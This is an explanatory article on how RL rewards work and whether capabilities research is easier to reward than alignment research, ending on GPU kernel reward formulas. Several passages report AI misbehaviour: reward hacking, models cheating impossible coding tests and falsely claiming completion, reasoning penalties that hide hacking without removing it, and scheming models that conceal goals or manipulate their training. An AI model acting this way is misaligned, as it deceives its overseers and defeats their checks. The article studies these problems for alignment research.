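# Reinforcement learning environments for capabilities research and alignment research

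## What a research task needs to become a reinforcement learning environment

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system attempts a task, a rule scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies apply RL to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The first big gains came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The same method can in principle train a model to do AI research, and a few environments for that already exist.

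Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, or cheaper to train and run. Alignment research aims to make them reliably do what their developers and users intend. It is easy to turn a faster program or a higher benchmark score into a reward, but less obvious how to reward research for making a system behave as intended when nobody is checking. If models become good at whatever reinforcement learning (RL) can reward, they may become strong capabilities researchers well before they become useful alignment researchers. Whether this worry is justified depends first on what RL needs from a task, and much of that follows from a short piece of arithmetic.

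### How a reward changes a model

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that determine how probable each next word is. During RL training, the model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. The rollouts differ because the model draws its words at random from those probabilities. Each rollout gets a reward, which is a single number. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the word choices in higher-reward rollouts become more probable and those in lower-reward rollouts less probable. It repeats this process for hundreds or thousands of steps.

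An RL environment consists of a task, the tools and setting in which the model attempts it, and a rule that turns each attempt into a reward. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the environments that the company Prime Intellect used to train a model with 106 billion weights. The programming environment has 8,600 problems. The model writes Python code, a program runs it against up to 15 test cases in an isolated container, and the result sets the reward. This reward is automatic, meaning that a program computes it without a person or AI judge. More than 4,000 of these containers run at once. The software-engineering environments are closer to real work. The model gets a code repository and up to 200 turns to fix a reported issue, and then the repository's own tests run.

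Many open projects compute the weight change with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any such algorithm needs some idea of what counts as a good reward on a given task, since a middling score may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. The older standard method trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to supply that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others in its group:

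A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, A_i is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the rewards in the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of everything in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. In the basic version, the whole rollout shares one advantage, so a good step in a failed attempt also becomes less likely.

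The recipe can work very well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained a model, R1-Zero, with 16 rollouts per question and rewards only for correct answers and the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Eight attempts at a hard problem

Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, gets eight tries at it, and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The chance that all eight tries fail is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. When that happens, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, the weights do not change, and the compute used to generate and grade the tries is wasted.

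In another 28% of groups, exactly one of the eight rollouts succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(1 × 7)/8, or about 0.331. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, or about −0.38. The seven failures' advantages add up to the same magnitude as the success's.

| Successes among eight rollouts | Share of groups at a 5% success rate | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
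|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 5% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 or more | under 1% | +1.29 or less | −0.77 or lower |

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call a group "silent" when all its rollouts get the same reward. If p is the success rate and G the number of rollouts, a group is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model nearly always solves is as useless as one that it nearly always fails. They also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the weight change is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, which peaks when half the attempts succeed. The useful range is fairly wide. *DRIFT* (2026) puts the share of informative groups at 83% or more for success rates between 20% and 80%. Real problem sets still include problems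 outside this range. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems would give a mid-sized open model no signal at eight rollouts each. About 11% would give none at any group size, because the model had solved them either every time or never in 64 recorded attempts.

Larger groups help, since at a 5% success rate only about 4% of groups of 64 rollouts are silent. The open training system *DAPO* (2025) discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that sampling until a task has produced both a success and a failure takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average, where p is the success rate. That is 20 rollouts at a success rate of 5% and 200 at 0.5%. A single success is also an unreliable guide, because the weights move towards that one example, including its accidental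 features. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) analyses this problem as a low signal-to-noise ratio.

### What the arithmetic asks of a research task

At a minimum, the model must sometimes succeed at the task before training starts. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment-building startups and AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Several said a task needs a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Research tasks can partly avoid this requirement when the reward is a measurement rather than a pass or fail. For example, if the task is to lower a model's error within a fixed amount of training, eight proposals that run will give eight different errors, which GRPO can compare even if none beats the best known method.

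Measurements are noisy, though. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different results. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a group of eight equally good proposals whose scores differ only by luck still produces full-sized advantages. These errors cancel over many groups, but that takes more rollouts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that purely random errors mostly slow learning down. If a checker wrongly accepts a share *a* of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share *b* of good ones, the learning signal shrinks to 1 − a − b of its full strength. In one experiment the survey cites, a model with 7 billion weights rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test even though the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards.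 Another model collapsed with 30% of the rewards flipped, so nobody should count on that much tolerance.

A reward must also track the goal, and research tasks seem weaker than mathematics in this respect. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which a language model proposes changes to the code that trains a much smaller one. The reward is the reciprocal of the small model's validation loss (its error at predicting text outside its training data) after 25 minutes of training. This is a clean measurement by the standards of AI research, but it is still a proxy for what a company wants, which is methods that work on large models. Si and colleagues warn that the best ideas at small scale may not carry over. A held-out test, on data or tasks that the agent never sees, would catch a method that fits only one dataset, but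 it would catch a method that fails at a thousand times the size only if it included a training run at that size.

Training can make a proxy diverge from its goal through reward hacking, in which a model raises the reward without doing what the reward stands for. Early in their project, Si and colleagues several times got proposals that leaked future text to the small model, in effect showing it the answers, so they rewrote the evaluation to block this. In *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to RL on small budgets, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

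A hack does more damage than noise because training reinforces it. In the worked example, one successful trick among eight rollouts gets the same +2.65 as an honest solution would, so the trick becomes more likely in each later group. Gupta and Joshi cite a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When exploiting a similar flaw was rewarded only half the time, the model never learned to do it. Gupta and Joshi's reading is that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and one family of models, and they found no training studies on checkers for long tasks with tools, so applying the lesson to research tasks is only a reasonable guess. The people Barber and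 Denain interviewed seem to have made the same guess, since they consistently named resistance to hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

Each rollout should also take little time and compute, because training can require millions of them. R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million, and a program could check each answer almost instantly. In the environment of Si and colleagues, testing one proposal occupies eight GPUs, the chips on which AI models train, for 25 minutes, so testing a group of 128 at once takes 1,024 GPUs. Testing 5.3 million proposals would take nearly 18 million GPU-hours, not counting the model that writes them. Rollouts must also be repeatable. Each needs a fresh and identical copy of the setting, or differences in reward will reflect the setting rather than the model's choices. Software containers make this easy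 because they reset in seconds, but an experiment with human volunteers can't be reset that way.

Training a better researcher probably also requires many different tasks, though a single good task is enough for a benchmark. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had a language model write small puzzle environments, each with its own problem generator and checker, and kept the 418 that survived filtering. With the total number of training problems held constant, spreading them over more environments gave better results on outside reasoning tests. Si and colleagues, by contrast, trained on one prompt per environment, repeated at every step. Hundreds of distinct research problems are harder to produce than hundreds of puzzles, because each needs a working codebase and a trustworthy measurement. Such problems are part of what AI companies now pay outside firms to build.

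### Judging, searching and training

People use scores in AI research for three purposes, and results about one of them often get quoted as if they covered the others.

The most modest use of a measurement is to judge a finished piece of research, as when a benchmark shows how well a model trained with a new method performs. One measurement may be enough, and it can be slow and expensive.

A score can also guide a search. In hill-climbing, an agent proposes a change, measures the result, keeps the change if it raised the score, and tries again. The agent's weights can stay fixed throughout. *HarnessTTT* (2026) places discovery systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve in this category. Their language model stays frozen while the program it writes improves, so the model learns nothing from one problem that it could use on the next.

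Training demands more of an environment than search does, because the score changes the model's weights. All the conditions above apply to training, whereas search can manage with far fewer attempts and needs only one of them to turn out well. Si and colleagues tried both on the same measurement. Ten rounds of search, with 80 proposals a round, found a recipe that reached a target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the original code. RL over some 8,700 proposals improved the average proposal but not the best one. The search used stronger models than the RL run, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result is consistent with how standard RL works, since it maximises the average reward, which can rise without any new discovery.

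Some systems update a model's weights without aiming to produce a better model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) trains an open model on a single problem, with an objective that favours the highest-scoring attempts. A run takes 25,600 rollouts and costs around $500. The goal is one record-breaking solution, and the trained model is only a means to it. Success of this kind shows that a score can drive weight updates, but not that the model would be a better researcher on the next problem.

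### A task that is easy to check and impossible to learn

Trainability is how much RL can improve a model at a task at an affordable cost. It can be zero even for a task that any programmer could grade. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a puzzle about a star-shaped network in which ten branches of length ten leave a central point, and the model must write out the path from the centre to a named tip. A few lines of code can check an answer unambiguously by following the listed links, so the task is close to ideal for evaluating models.

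Their model, with 1.5 billion weights, never produced a correct path, so no group of attempts gave a training signal and plain RL taught it nothing. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three published methods that might have helped: giving credit for intermediate steps, rewarding progress, and encouraging at least one success among many attempts. All three also failed, because without any successes they had little to work with. When a stronger model scored the steps, the trained model did receive partial credit, but its answers often degenerated into repeated words.

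Changing the tasks worked. With an equal number of smaller networks added, each with five branches of length five, the model learned to solve the large ones using the same algorithm. Some easy tasks didn't help. With only two branches, the model often learned to try two and stop. With paths of length two, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases, it mastered the easy tasks but made no progress on the hard ones.

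So whether a task is trainable depends on the task itself, on what the model can already do, and on which other tasks the model trains on alongside it. Even with an objective test, an open research problem may be untrainable today because no current model ever passes. It may become trainable next year, either because models have improved or because somebody has found the right easier problems to include in training.

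### Where capabilities and alignment research overlap

Capabilities research and alignment research are defined by their purposes, which can overlap. In the last RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, DeepSeek's researchers trained one model for reasoning, helpfulness and safety in the same run. They combined automatic rewards for mathematics, code and logic with scores from two learned reward models, one trained on 66,000 comparisons of how helpful answers were and the other on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Helpfulness alone serves both purposes, since a model that does what users ask is better aligned and also a better product. The learned rewards were less dependable than the automatic ones, and the researchers used them only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

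Reward hacking also falls under both alignment and capabilities research. It is a central alignment problem because a model that games its tests is not doing what its developers intend. It also spoils capabilities training, so companies have a commercial reason to work on it.

Barber and Denain note that RL from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, came before the mathematics and coding environments. If RLHF counts as alignment, then alignment arguably had rewards first, but those rewards were for behaving well rather than for doing alignment research. A research environment has to reward the model for a finding or a method, and the evidence for that usually comes from a system other than the model being trained.

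Si and colleagues' second environment has that structure. The model proposes a way of training a small model, a program carries out the proposal, and the reward is the small model's accuracy on a mathematics test. If a measure of honesty replaced the mathematics test, the same setup would reward alignment research. Some alignment problems have a usable measure. Others are what researchers call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success, so there is no measure to use as the reward. Even where a measure exists, it has to stay valid while a model makes thousands of attempts to raise its score.

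## Arguments that capabilities research is easier to reward

Progress in capabilities research is often easier to measure, which is the usual reason for expecting AI to learn it before alignment research. But this explanation combines several separate problems. People may be unable to tell whether a piece of research is right. They may be able to tell but have no way to train a model to produce more of it. Or the only decisive test may be too dangerous to run. These problems affect different parts of alignment research, and some of them also affect capabilities research.

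### Numbers, experiments and arguments

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research into three domains by how people check it in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. In "number-go-up" domains, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved. His standard example is a language model's error at predicting internet text. In "normal science", such as biology or physics, people ask whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. There is no single number to check, but experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or futurism, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much at the time someone has to judge the work, so people think about it, argue, and come to a view.

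Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how its claims can be checked, regardless of how deep or original the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because observation and mathematics could test it. A forecast about 2040 does count because nobody can check it when they need to use it, even though it will eventually turn out right or wrong.

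His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To automate a kind of research, developers need to tell good work from bad. They can train on the verdict directly, and they can also use it to improve a system by trial and error.
2. People do this best where a number goes up, fairly well in normal science, and poorly in conceptual research, where disagreements tend to persist.
3. Capabilities research has many numbers to raise, while some alignment research is conceptual.
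4. So some alignment research will probably be harder to automate than capabilities research.

The first premise covers both judging and training, but nearly all the evidence for the training part is about judging. Carlsmith argues from humanity's track record, in which the sciences have made clear progress and their experts mostly agree on what that progress was. Such agreement can take years or decades to form, which is far too slow for scoring rollouts. A field can therefore have an excellent record of sorting good research from bad and still provide no usable reward for an RL environment.

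Not all alignment research is hard to measure. Carlsmith thinks a lot of it is ordinary experimental science. His examples include work by Betley and colleagues, who found that language models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways, and by Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its reward hacking without removing it. Researchers can also measure some alignment problems directly, such as how often a model cheats on its tests or tells users what they want to hear.

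Experimental alignment research has practical advantages as well. Anyone who has a model's weights can inspect any part of it and run experiments at computer speed, whereas biologists have to wait for cells to grow and neuroscientists have limited access to a living brain. Carlsmith adds that these experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments. A rollout that studies how a finished model behaves can use the model as it is, whereas the environment of Si and colleagues has to train a new small model to score each proposal. This advantage would shrink if the behaviour under study came from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, because researchers would then have to repeat that stage under different conditions.

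The conceptual part of alignment research, as Carlsmith describes it, includes defining agency precisely, making the first proposals for methods that nobody can yet test, analysing how an AI might become dangerous, and writing overall safety strategies. He asks only for AI that matches the best human researchers, so developers need only recognise expert-level work, which is easier than recognising the truth. Analytic philosophers, for instance, often agree that an argument is new or an objection forceful while disagreeing about the answer. A reward based on that kind of agreement might produce a model that writes good philosophy papers, but it is much less clear that it would help anyone decide whether a particular AI system is safe.

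### When the judges are wrong

A reward based on expert approval is only as good as the experts' judgement. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this judgement is often systematically wrong in alignment research. The paper places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea it takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, have no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

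A fuzzy task can still be used for training if people judge it reliably. Nobody can write down exact rules for whether a photograph contains a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so their answers make a good reward. Bowkis and colleagues explain current models' skill at writing in much the same way. They worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, where people's judgement goes wrong in a consistent direction. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, most of whom believed in a "luminiferous aether", a medium that was supposed to carry light. If those physicists had trained an AI on their approval, it would presumably have learned to write excellent papers about a medium that doesn't exist.

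Gupta and Joshi's survey of faulty checkers showed that consistent mistakes by a checker are much worse for RL than random ones. Reviewers make a consistent mistake when they all miss the same kind of error. They then reward work that contains it, so training removes the errors they notice and keeps the ones they miss.

Bowkis and colleagues compare the two fields by what each can measure. Capabilities researchers can usually measure the property they want, so they can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a deployed model will take misaligned actions, but they can't put a sufficiently advanced model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what it does. They have to use proxies, including tests of honesty, signals from inside the network, attacks by people trying to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on weaker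 models. Someone must then decide how much to infer about the advanced model from a good result on a proxy, and Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to fail at this step.

If they are right, the argument has a consequence for judging and another for training. Alignment research can pass a careful human review and still be wrong. And a model that learns from such reviews will make the kind of mistake that reviewers overlook. Some of its mistakes may also be ones that no human would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test what is going on. (A scheming model, in their usage, is one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.)

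Their evidence about current models supports a more general worry that rewards are hard to get right. When testers gave Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, coding tasks that were impossible to complete, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. But coding tasks are about as clearly defined as tasks get, and capabilities research involves a lot of coding, so these figures are little evidence about whether alignment research is harder to reward.

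### Ten papers with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues make a stronger case with the overall safety assessment, which they see as the final product of alignment research. This is an estimate, based on all the available evidence, of the probability that the next model is not scheming. It can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is correct. Suppose ten papers each offer some evidence that the model isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. Anyone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

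The error can be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the probability of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the results are treated as independent, ten of them change the odds by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, even after all ten papers, there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, which is roughly fifty times higher even though there are no mistakes within the individual papers.

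Assessing the overall safety of a new model is primarily a problem of judgment, since a company has to do it whether or not it trains a model to help. It would also make a very poor RL task. An environment could score a weather forecaster who predicts a 5% chance of rain on a thousand occasions by counting how often it rained. But a company makes perhaps one overall safety assessment for each new model. That assessment can be scored only against a single yes-or-no outcome, whether the model is scheming, and a scheming model will try to conceal it.

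Other sciences can tolerate fallible judgement because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works better in physics, where people can test hypotheses easily, than in psychology, and argue that alignment researchers can't rely on it at all. If an assessment is too optimistic, the company deploys a misaligned model before anyone finds the error, and a catastrophe may be what reveals it. They conclude that AI researchers must do these hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. Since human approval is not a sound reward for these tasks, the remaining options are to train on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or to break the hard tasks into pieces that people can judge.

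Evidence does correct some alignment research. Researchers make predictions about current models, and other researchers show that some of those predictions are false. Carlsmith notes that several ideas about deceptive models and about supervising AI were purely theoretical when first proposed and became testable as models improved. Bowkis and colleagues accept that today's methods can be tested on today's models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot because their written reasoning reveals it. They think this kind of correction is missing for models more capable than people, and it is hard to see what would replace it there.

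### Feedback that is unsafe to collect

Griffin (2026) bases his whole argument in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* on the danger of the decisive test. He wrote it as a note for the alignment team at the AI Security Institute and says it contains very little that is new, but it is still the clearest statement of the point.

For many tasks, it is difficult to get feedback that is both direct and safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it doesn't. Testing the drug on cells in a dish harms nobody, but it may provide little evidence about whether the drug works in patients.

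Griffin gives making money as an example of a goal with a convenient range of tests. A developer could train an AI to increase the value of a virtual trading wallet, a real one, or a whole company by any legal means. Each step tests more directly whether the AI is economically useful, and each carries more financial and legal risk. But the risk rises gradually, and even when using a whole company as the test, an irresponsible developer could probably get feedback more than once. Developers can also score fuzzy tasks by their consequences. It is hard to tell whether a document about company culture is any good, but profits may eventually give some indication. Similarly, nobody can grade a research idea by looking at it, but a good one should eventually improve a model's benchmark results.

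The direct test of a method for aligning a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people, is to build the system with that method and see what happens. If the method fails, there may be no chance to update the weights and try again. A model could pass the safe tests, such as whether the research looks good to human reviewers, without having solved anything. So alignment research may have no feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct, while capabilities research has a good deal of it. Griffin adds that although the feedback from capabilities research is safe to collect, the AI that this research produces may be dangerous.

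This argument applies to judging as much as to training, because deploying one misaligned superintelligence is a disaster whether or not the result is used for training. But rare rewards mostly hurt training, and Griffin concedes in a footnote that they seem to affect alignment and capabilities about equally. The arithmetic supports this, since the number of rollouts needed depends on the success rate, whatever the research is for. Rare rewards make his own example of the company nearly useless as an RL environment, because a valuation changes slowly and it would be very hard to tell which of an AI's thousands of decisions had changed it.

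In another footnote, Griffin says that the line between alignment and capabilities is blurry and that he really means the difference between getting what you want and getting what you can measure. If so, his conclusion is close to true by definition, because whatever people can measure is easier to reward. The argument is more substantial if alignment research has its usual meaning, which includes all the experiments on current models. It then depends on how much researchers can learn from those experiments about systems more capable than people. Griffin names this as one of the underlying disagreements. Another is whether AI capabilities will keep rising smoothly or make sudden jumps.

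One reader of the note replied that progress so far has been rapid but very continuous, and that the gaps between model releases are getting smaller. If that continues, each model will be quite similar to the next, so testing today's model could give feedback that is safe and still fairly direct. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues analyse also depends on small gaps, since each generation of AI helps to align one that is only slightly more capable. They explain that the plan could fail if a model learns to manipulate its own training. Every earlier paper that had disregarded this possibility would then become unreliable at once, even if the model was only a little more capable than its predecessor.

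Mathematical proof is another form of feedback that is safe to collect, and it is excellent for RL because a program can check a formal proof. But someone still has to argue that the theorem describes the real system and that the property it guarantees is the one people care about, and a proof checker cannot grade that argument.

### Recognising an insight and learning to have one

Even a perfect test for good research might not be enough to train a good researcher. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay illustrated this with two published figures for how long it takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. One is about 1 millisecond and the other about 10. The commenter thinks the shorter figure actually measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between the cells, and that people who quote it have assumed reabsorption clears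 the gap. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, so to make progress, someone has to suspect that one of the experiments isn't measuring what the experimenters think it is.

This is still normal science by Carlsmith's definition, because an experiment can test the suspicion once somebody has it. Carlsmith and the reader disagreed about whether that is enough. The reader agreed that rewarding an AI for each insight that passes its test should work for a highly capable AI, which will find whatever testable insights there are, but doubted that it would work for a model of roughly human ability with a realistic amount of RL.

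The way RL works gives some support to the doubt. If a model has the necessary idea only once in ten thousand attempts, it will learn almost nothing however good the test is, as with the star-shaped networks of Prakash and Buvanesh. This argument is only about training and doesn't address how well people can judge a finished insight.

The reader also said that some of a model's answers can't be checked. If a developer asks a model whether an analysis is missing a key idea, a person can usually confirm an omission the model names, but nobody can confirm an answer that nothing is missing. Developers can therefore reward a model for finding real omissions, but they can't reliably penalise it for overlooking them unless they planted the omissions beforehand.

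Carlsmith replied that capabilities research faces the same difficulty. A new architecture comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is also a rare idea that is easy to test once someone has it. He was looking for reasons why alignment research would be harder than capabilities research, and general pessimism about RL applies to both. The reader mostly agreed, and expected that if RL fails to make AI good at conceptual thinking, it will also fail to make it very good at ordinary science.

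This argument doesn't by itself favour capabilities research, but it could if alignment research depends more on rare ideas. Much of capabilities research advances by small improvements, and a proposal that reduces a model's error half as much as the best one does still earns a usable reward, while in alignment research there is no obvious way to reward half of a good definition of agency. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the work in either field can be rewarded for partial progress.

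### Scores for alignment, guesses in capabilities

Researchers can often change an alignment question slightly so that its answers can be scored. If they ask whether removing certain documents from the training data makes a model better behaved, somebody has to interpret an experiment. If they ask which filter reduces misbehaviour most per document removed, an agent can try many filters and keep the best. Similarly, if they suspect that some RL environments teach models to misbehave in general, an agent can build many such environments and measure how each affects a model. This would be tedious for a person but takes an agent only compute.

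This is hill-climbing with the agent's weights fixed, and it encourages reward hacking. For example, a filter might lower the measured misbehaviour by removing just the documents that resemble the test questions. Designers can keep a held-out test that the agent can't access, and set traps that only a cheating agent would trigger. But they still have to choose the measure of misbehaviour, which is a proxy. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to eventually make this choice, and warn that a flaw in an agent's metric would then affect all the research that optimises it.

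Capabilities research is less clear-cut than its benchmarks make it look. Carlsmith, who says that he is not a capabilities researcher, has the impression that it involves a lot of research taste: forming hypotheses, interpreting odd results, and choosing which experiment to run next. The most expensive of these choices is probably which ideas to try at full scale. Small experiments are cheap and produce many apparent improvements, but a company can afford only a few of its largest training runs, and some of the improvements will disappear at that size. No automatic reward for a 25-minute run measures how well a researcher can predict which ones will. Benchmarks are also only proxies for usefulness, since a company can raise its model's score by training on problems that resemble the benchmark without making the model much more useful. Bowkis and colleagues write that the properties capabilities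 researchers target are generally easy to measure, but they leave out most of these difficulties.

Both fields train and search on proxies, but they differ in whether researchers can check how good a proxy is. A company that picks ideas by their results on small models can try some of them on a large one, compare the gains and adjust its small tests. A wrong guess may waste an expensive run, but the company can then try again. Alignment researchers can do the same for current models by comparing a model's test results with what it later does for millions of users, but not for a model whose failure would be irreversible or one that behaves well only when it detects a test. The argument for an asymmetry is therefore strong for research on those two kinds of model and fairly weak for most of the experiments that alignment researchers run today.

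### Five research tasks compared

It makes more sense to rate individual tasks than whole fields. Kernel tuning means rewriting a small program that does arithmetic on a GPU so that it runs faster. Its reward is close to its goal, because the developer wants speed and correct results, and a program can measure both. Training-run tuning aims to train a better model with the same compute, and its weak point is that results from small models may not hold for large ones.

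A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The score for a defence against jailbreaks has to combine the share of attacks that fail with the share of harmless requests that the model still answers. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Deciding whether an answer is harmful often takes an AI judge, so the reward is not fully automatic. New attacks may also differ from those in the test. Overall, though, this task looks more like training-run tuning than the rest of alignment research does.

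An interpretability claim explains how some part of a network produces a behaviour. Researchers can test the claim by altering that part and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Carlsmith cites work in which Lindsey and colleagues validated their explanations this way. A program could turn such predictions into a reward, but an explanation can predict a few alterations correctly and still leave out most of what matters. The overall safety assessment fails nearly every condition that makes work easy to reward.

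The ratings in the table are rough judgements that follow from these arguments, and better models or cheaper experiments would change several of them.

| Condition | Kernel tuning | Training-run tuning | Jailbreak defence | Interpretability claim | Overall safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes succeeds before training | Yes | Yes, if small gains count | Yes, if partial defences count | Sometimes, for simple behaviours | Unknown, since nobody can confirm a success |
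| Automatic reward | Yes: correctness tests and measured speed | Yes: error after a fixed amount of training | Partly: often needs an AI judge of harm | Partly: tests of predicted effects | No |
| Reward tracks the goal | Well, if the tests are sound | Partly: gains may vanish at scale | Partly: new attacks may differ | Weakly: a partial explanation can pass | Poorly: reviewers' approval is not correctness |
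| Cheap rollouts | Yes | No | Moderately | Moderately | No |
| Repeatable setting | Yes | Yes, apart from random variation | Yes, with a fixed set of attacks | Yes | No |
| Many distinct tasks | Yes | Some, each with its own codebase | Yes, across models and attacks | Yes, across models and behaviours | No: about one for each new model |
| Real outcome is safe to check | Yes | Yes, but expensive | Mostly, for current models | Yes, for current models | No |

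## Experiments training models to write faster GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a larger computation, such as multiplying two matrices. AI developers usually write their models in PyTorch, a Python library with a ready-made kernel for each common operation. If a network multiplies two matrices, doubles every entry and then sets the negative entries to zero, PyTorch normally runs three kernels in turn, and each writes its whole result to memory for the next one to read back. A custom kernel can do all three steps while the data is still on the chip. Engineers call this fusion, and many of the available speedups come from it.

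Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so this is capabilities research with commercial value. Kernel writing also looks ideal for an RL environment, because the PyTorch code defines the right answer. A program can run the PyTorch code and the new kernel on the same random inputs, compare the outputs and time both. This takes seconds, compared with 25 minutes per proposal for Si and colleagues.

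Most studies test their models on KernelBench, a public set of 250 PyTorch programs to rewrite with custom kernels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations, and Level 3 has 50 whole networks. The usual score is the share of programs that the model rewrites correctly and speeds up by at least a given factor.

### What one kernel earns

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, start from a typical reward:

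R = C + C × min(T_reference / T_kernel, 3)

C is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the two T's are running times. If PyTorch takes 12 milliseconds and the model's kernel takes 8, the speedup is 1.5 and the reward is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. An incorrect kernel gets 0 however fast it is, and the cap at 3 limits how much a faulty timing can inflate the reward. But a correct kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed already gets 2, so making a wrong kernel correct raises the reward four times as much as then making it 1.5 times as fast.

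Other projects weigh speed differently. *AutoTriton* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) rewards only correctness. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains models to write kernels for AMD's chips, gives 0.4 for code that compiles, another 1.0 if it is correct, and up to 1.5 more for speed, calculated as 0.375 × (log₂ speedup)². The partial credit helps when a model rarely writes a correct kernel. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu et al., 2026) gives −1 for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if its running time is more than 5% below PyTorch's, and 3 if it also beats torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, by the same margin.

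| Result | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *AMDKernelVault* | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, but the output is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Correct, same speed as PyTorch | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Correct, 1.5 times as fast | 1 | 2.5 | 1.53 | 2 or 3 |
| Correct, 4 times as fast | 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 2 or 3 |

The reward formula makes a large difference. When Dai and colleagues replaced their stepped reward with the raw speedup, the share of KernelBench problems on which their model beat torch.compile fell from 96.8% to 60.4%. They argue that the raw speedup mostly rewards the model for easy kernels, because some operations have much more room for improvement than others.

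### Kernels that never run

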